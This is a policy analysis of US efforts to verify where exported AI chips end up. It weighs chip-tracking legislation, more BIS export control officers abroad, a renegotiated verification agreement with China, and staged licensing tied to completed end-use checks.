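Congress is close to requiring some form of chip verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

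In early November, lawmakers were considering the bill and two other chip measures for the annual defense bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The other two are the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reported that on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three needed to go into the defense bill. None of them was law on December 5, because both houses still had to pass the defense bill and the President had to sign it. Their chances are good, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

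Nvidia's position has changed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, even as its trade association publicly doubted this. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But its order to the neoclouds less than three weeks later makes his account easy to believe, since a company is unlikely to impose on its customers a tool it thinks cannot work.

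This is not an endorsement of the tracking bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and has since returned, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after two House committees interviewed him. He acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks accused him of now supporting legislation that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat, but Banks meant his own bill on chip sales, not the tracking bill.

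The act's effect will depend on its final wording. Faisal describes a duty to use location tracking or inventory monitoring, which may be broader or narrower than the three options in the earlier draft. If inspections or company statements are enough, an exporter could comply without adding location checks to its chips, and a warehouse of convincing replicas could still pass inspection.

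## Would more officers or a new agreement with China help?

More officers would help most in the countries that chips pass through on their way to mainland China. On the mainland, the need for MOFCOM's consent probably limits the number of visits more than BIS's staffing does. A new agreement could make each visit more useful, but Beijing would want something in return, and a failed negotiation could leave BIS with fewer visits than it has now. Some cheaper fixes don't need Chinese consent.

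### From 11 officers to 30, or to 65

In June 2025 Kessler told a House subcommittee that BIS's fiscal 2026 budget request would let it station 30 Export Control Officers abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*. The request was for 18 more, so the 30 must include the analyst in Ottawa. Congress funded only part of the request, which is probably why Kessler gave a figure of 25 in July 2026. BIS has since asked for another 40 officers in fiscal 2027, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

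Some members of Congress also want a legal minimum number of officers. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced the Export Controls Enforcement Act (H.R. 4505) in July 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), required at least 20 officers. The amended bill requires at least 30, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 41 votes to 3 on April 22, 2026, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

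In June, Kamlager-Dove offered the bill again as an amendment to a larger one (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, 2026). BIS would have 90 days to set up a five-year program, and its director would work with the State Department to choose posts so that every region had an officer. The amendment provides no funding. If Congress has already paid for about 25 posts, a minimum of 30 would add only about five. The minimum would mainly prevent a later administration from shrinking the corps during those five years.

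| Proposal | Officers abroad | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 request | 18 more, for a total of 30 | Congress paid for part, probably bringing the total to 25 |
| H.R. 4505 as introduced | At least 20 | Replaced by the amended bill |
| H.R. 4505 as amended | At least 30 | Committee approval is the last confirmed step |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 40 more, for a total of 65 | Senate draft gives BIS most of the money but sets no number |

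The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), dated November 12, would give BIS $414 million of the $450 million the agency requested. BIS would have no deadline for spending $94 million of that, which would suit an agency that takes years to fill a post abroad. The draft is not law, and its paragraph on BIS lets the agency decide how many officers to hire.

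Few of the officers that Congress paid for in 2026 seem to have arrived. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, still put the number of officers at 11 in April. In June, Sheppard Mullin wrote of "newly deployed" officers watching transit routes but did not say where they were posted. BIS has not announced where the new officers will go.

Nobody has published an analysis that supports 20, 30 or 65 officers. The amended bill cites Kessler's wish for 30, but BIS refused when the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked it to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check. Without that estimate, Congress can't tell how many officers BIS needs.

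### Is a lack of staff the problem?

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, makes the fullest case for more money. The staff found that BIS could not afford enough end-use checks and had made few in countries where companies were passing American chips to Russia. Some of these countries had sharply increased their imports of those chips in 2022 and 2023. The staff blamed Congress for giving BIS a "shoestring budget" while its duties grew.

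GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that deals with risky foreign technology inside the United States, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Export enforcement gained 76, and few of those were abroad. So the investigators were right about the officers, even if they overstated the case for BIS as a whole.

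The numbers also support adding officers, at least for the world as a whole. Each officer now averages about 147 checks a year, so 40 more could add about 5,900, bringing the total to roughly four times what BIS does now. The cost would be moderate. BIS has requested $151.9 million for 290 special agents and the additional officers, or about half a million dollars a person. At that rate, each extra check would cost about $3,500, though the true figure is probably higher because officers abroad need housing and travel money that agents in the United States do not.

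However, those extra checks would make more work in Washington, where specialists would have to choose 5,900 more shipments and someone would have to follow up on the bad results. If the ratings matched those of the Russia-related checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023, the new officers' checks would produce about 330 unfavorable results a year, each of which should lead to an inquiry, and about 820 unverified ones. *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* (Torres, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS has asked for 57 more analysts in the office that selects the checks, which would relieve some of the extra workload. Congress would waste money if it paid for the officers but not the analysts.

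The extra checks would probably also find less, on average, than the current ones. If specialists choose well, they already send officers to the most suspicious buyers, and the next 5,900 would be less suspicious.

More visits would also not help if senior officials did not act on the results. Former Commerce Department officials have alleged failures to act on evidence of chip smuggling under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. If the allegations are true, posting more officers abroad would not fix the problem.

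### Why China is different

The case for more staff is weakest on the mainland. BIS approved 238 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2023 but only 174 in fiscal 2024. A shortage of officers does not explain the drop, since there is no sign that BIS had fewer officers there in the second year. Even if only two were working, they averaged 87 verifications each in fiscal 2024, well below the present worldwide average. They may still have been busy, because officers in Beijing and Hong Kong also cover other countries and travel long distances.

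Ten times as many checks in China as in fiscal 2024 would be 1,740 a year. At the average pace, that would take about 12 officers, more than BIS had worldwide in 2025. If all the checks were on the mainland, MOFCOM would have to approve about seven visits every working day, and China would have to give visas to the additional officers. BIS would still be checking only about one shipment in a thousand.

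One or two more officers in Beijing would not give BIS anything close to full coverage, but they could still be useful if MOFCOM let them make visits. They could shorten the delay between consent and inspection, and an officer who spoke good Chinese and understood chip factories might notice more on each visit.

### Where extra officers would matter most

The case for more officers is strongest in Southeast Asia, because a single officer in Singapore covers four of the five countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires additional licenses for advanced chips. The fifth country, Brazil, has no officer.

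The new licenses make local officers more valuable, since an officer in Kuala Lumpur could often complete a pre-license check within the typical 14 days, while an agent flying in from the United States usually could not. A local officer could also return to a data room without much notice if the host government agreed.

These countries probably have far fewer buyers of AI servers than there are shipments of American goods to China. BIS has not published the number of buyers, but suppose it is 300. Five new officers could make about 735 checks a year, enough to visit each buyer twice and also check suspicious addresses.

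The next best places to put new officers are the countries that supply Russia. The Senate investigators asked chip companies about their sales to ten places whose companies had, or might have, helped Russia get chips. BIS lists officers in four of them: Turkey, Finland, mainland China and Hong Kong. It lists none in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan or Uzbekistan, and none in Belarus, where an American officer would probably get little help. One officer in Central Asia might find out more than a third officer in Beijing would, even about what Chinese traders are doing.

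### What a better agreement would be worth

In December 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority proposed that the Commerce Department renegotiate the 2004 understanding with China or restrict exports further. The complaint, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarize it, is that the understanding stops BIS from making checks on its own terms and schedule. Michael McCaul, then the chairman, also wanted BIS to reform before Congress gave it more money. Congress instead raised the bureau's budget for 2026 before that year's two audits had appeared.

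Advance notice is probably the most important of the terms the committee wanted to change. If a company with weeks to prepare can hide half of what an officer would otherwise find, shortening the notice could be as effective as doubling the number of checks, without adding officers.

Extending the reported 180-day limit on requests to five years would give specialists roughly ten times as many shipments to choose from, because about nine tenths of the shipments from the past five years are now too old to check. BIS would not necessarily make more visits, but it could go back to a buyer when new evidence turned up. It could also catch companies that wait seven months before reselling a machine.

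A right to check goods that need no license would be important. The committee found that nearly 98% of the items on the US control list that went to China in 2020 were shipped without a license. If the understanding depends on End-User Statements, as GAO's account implies, it did not cover most of those shipments.

### What China would want in return

China would probably repeat the request for looser technology controls that Raimondo refused in August 2023. It might also ask the US to remove Chinese companies from the Entity List or permanently end the suspended Affiliates Rule.

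Beijing could also demand visits of its own. MOFCOM's rules already allow it to verify foreign users of Chinese dual-use goods, so Beijing could offer American officers faster access if Chinese officials could visit, say, an Ohio motor factory that uses Chinese rare earths. This would be the fairest trade, and it would make it hard for China to argue that the visits offend its sovereignty. But it would be very hard to get through Congress, especially if the factory supplied the Pentagon.

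The United States has less leverage than the quality of its chips suggests. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from a group that campaigns for tighter controls, quotes an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. But Beijing has been holding back imports of Nvidia's H200, and a threat to stop selling a product works poorly on a government that is already limiting purchases of it. Washington has more leverage over chipmaking equipment, because Chinese factories still want American machines, parts and service.

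The threat of the Entity List also has to be believable, and it became less so in 2026 while the administration held back new Chinese entries. H.R. 8169, a bill the committee approved 44 to 0 in April, would require the departments to vote within 30 days on proposals to add or remove a company. That could speed up the second step of the 60-day rule and give a company that passed a late check an earlier vote on its removal. But officials who did not want to upset Beijing could still vote no.

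FDD Action argues that Congress should write controls into law, since Beijing can otherwise hope to bargain them away at each summit. A law requiring BIS to refuse licenses to buyers it could not visit would make the threat of refusal more credible, because MOFCOM would have nothing to gain by waiting for a friendlier administration. But it would also leave American officials with less to offer in a negotiation, and the 2004 understanding came about when Washington was promising more trade.

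### What a refusal would cost

If China refused and Washington carried out the committee's threat, American exporters would be hurt first. The committee also recommended denying licenses for all China-bound items that the United States controls for national security reasons. A machine tool maker with an honest customer in Suzhou would lose the sale, and the customer could turn to a German or Japanese supplier.

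The MATCH Act, which the committee approved by 36 votes to 8 in April, was meant to address this problem for chipmaking equipment. According to FDD Action, the version then before the committee gave allied countries 150 days to match American restrictions. After that, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to any of their machines that contained American technology. This would protect American firms from losing sales to competitors, but it would cause a quarrel with the Netherlands and Japan.

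China could respond to an ultimatum by ending the visits altogether, as it did in practice for more than two years before October 2022. The 2004 understanding is a poor one, but BIS approved 412 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2023 and 2024 while it was in force. An ultimatum makes sense only if Washington is prepared to lose both the mainland part of those checks and the trade.

### A completed check for each license

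A more promising approach is to license a small quantity, inspect it, and then license the rest. BIS can attach conditions to a license without China's consent. It could, for example, approve the first 5,000 chips for a Chinese buyer and hold back the next 5,000 until an officer had seen where the first batch was. MOFCOM could still refuse a visit, but the buyer would then not receive the next batch.

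This could not apply to every license. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, and a check for each would take more than 200 officers. It would be more practical for licensed AI chips in China, since Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of the H200. If each buyer had five sites and an officer visited every site four times a year, there would be 200 visits a year, somewhat more than BIS approved for all goods in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. Fewer visits would be enough if the officer picked the sites at random.

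BIS has tied licenses to checks before, but it did not require the visit to take place before the next delivery. A missed check therefore had no consequences for the buyer. If BIS withheld the next license until the check was done, both the buyer and the exporter would have a reason to make sure the check happens.

The main drawback is delay. Inspections reportedly take place 100 days or more after they are requested, so Nvidia would wait more than three months between batches. MOFCOM could also delay its consent to hold up American sales when it wanted to favor Chinese chipmakers. But Beijing can already do that through its import licenses, so the United States would give up little.

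A completed check would also leave open the most contentious question, whether China's military is using the chips. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that, according to a November statement by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia sold at least 879,000 chips to buyers with links to China's military, but the committee's figure was for approvals, not sales. An officer could count those chips in a server room and still not know who was using them. Staged licensing is a good way to detect missing hardware, but it can't make a buyer trustworthy.

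### Cheaper repairs

Better targeting would probably help more in China than adding officers. If the riskiest tenth of exports accounted for half of all diversion, 174 checks on those exports would find as much diversion as 870 random checks. To get the same result by adding staff, BIS would need about five more officers and MOFCOM's consent to almost 700 more visits. Automated screening could also flag a shipment in its first week, when BIS would still have most of the 180 days left.

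The Senate investigators found that BIS's main computer systems date from 2006 and have had only patchwork repairs since. H.R. 4920, which the House committee approved 39 to 5 in April, would direct BIS to modernize them with better data analysis and data sharing. BIS would also need more than a directive, because it made its new targeting tools conditional on funding.

Enforcing deadlines would take even fewer resources. The 23 missed visits to Chinese and Hong Kong companies would have taken one officer about two months at the average pace. BIS needed only a weekly list of approved checks and a supervisor to review it.

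More pre-license checks would take officers' time but would not require new posts. BIS made only 54 such checks in fiscal 2025. If the 13 or so new posts Congress funded for 2026 were all filled, and those officers used a quarter of their visits for pre-license checks, they would add about 480 a year. Most of these should be in Southeast Asia, where BIS can get a quick answer. In China, BIS could reserve them for large first orders from unfamiliar buyers.

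Two other bills that the committee approved in April would help BIS enforce export controls. H.R. 8202 would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case, so an officer's late report would be less likely to miss the deadline. H.R. 6322 would pay informers 10 to 30% of the fines in large cases. Informers can reveal things that an officer counting servers in a warehouse might miss, such as that the servers are replicas.

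### What BIS has done since the audits

BIS has corrected individual cases, but the changes to the system that it has published so far are mostly promises. It had agreed to the new guidance, training and reports, and in its May 2026 reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General it added that its information technology office would help set up the controls for tracking verifications.

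The auditors gave BIS 60 days after each audit to send a detailed plan, setting deadlines of July 3 and August 22, 2026. No published figures yet show whether specialists now record why they choose a shipment, or how many approved checks in China are overdue. Congress could ask for this information, which would cost almost nothing to report, before it pays for 40 more officers.
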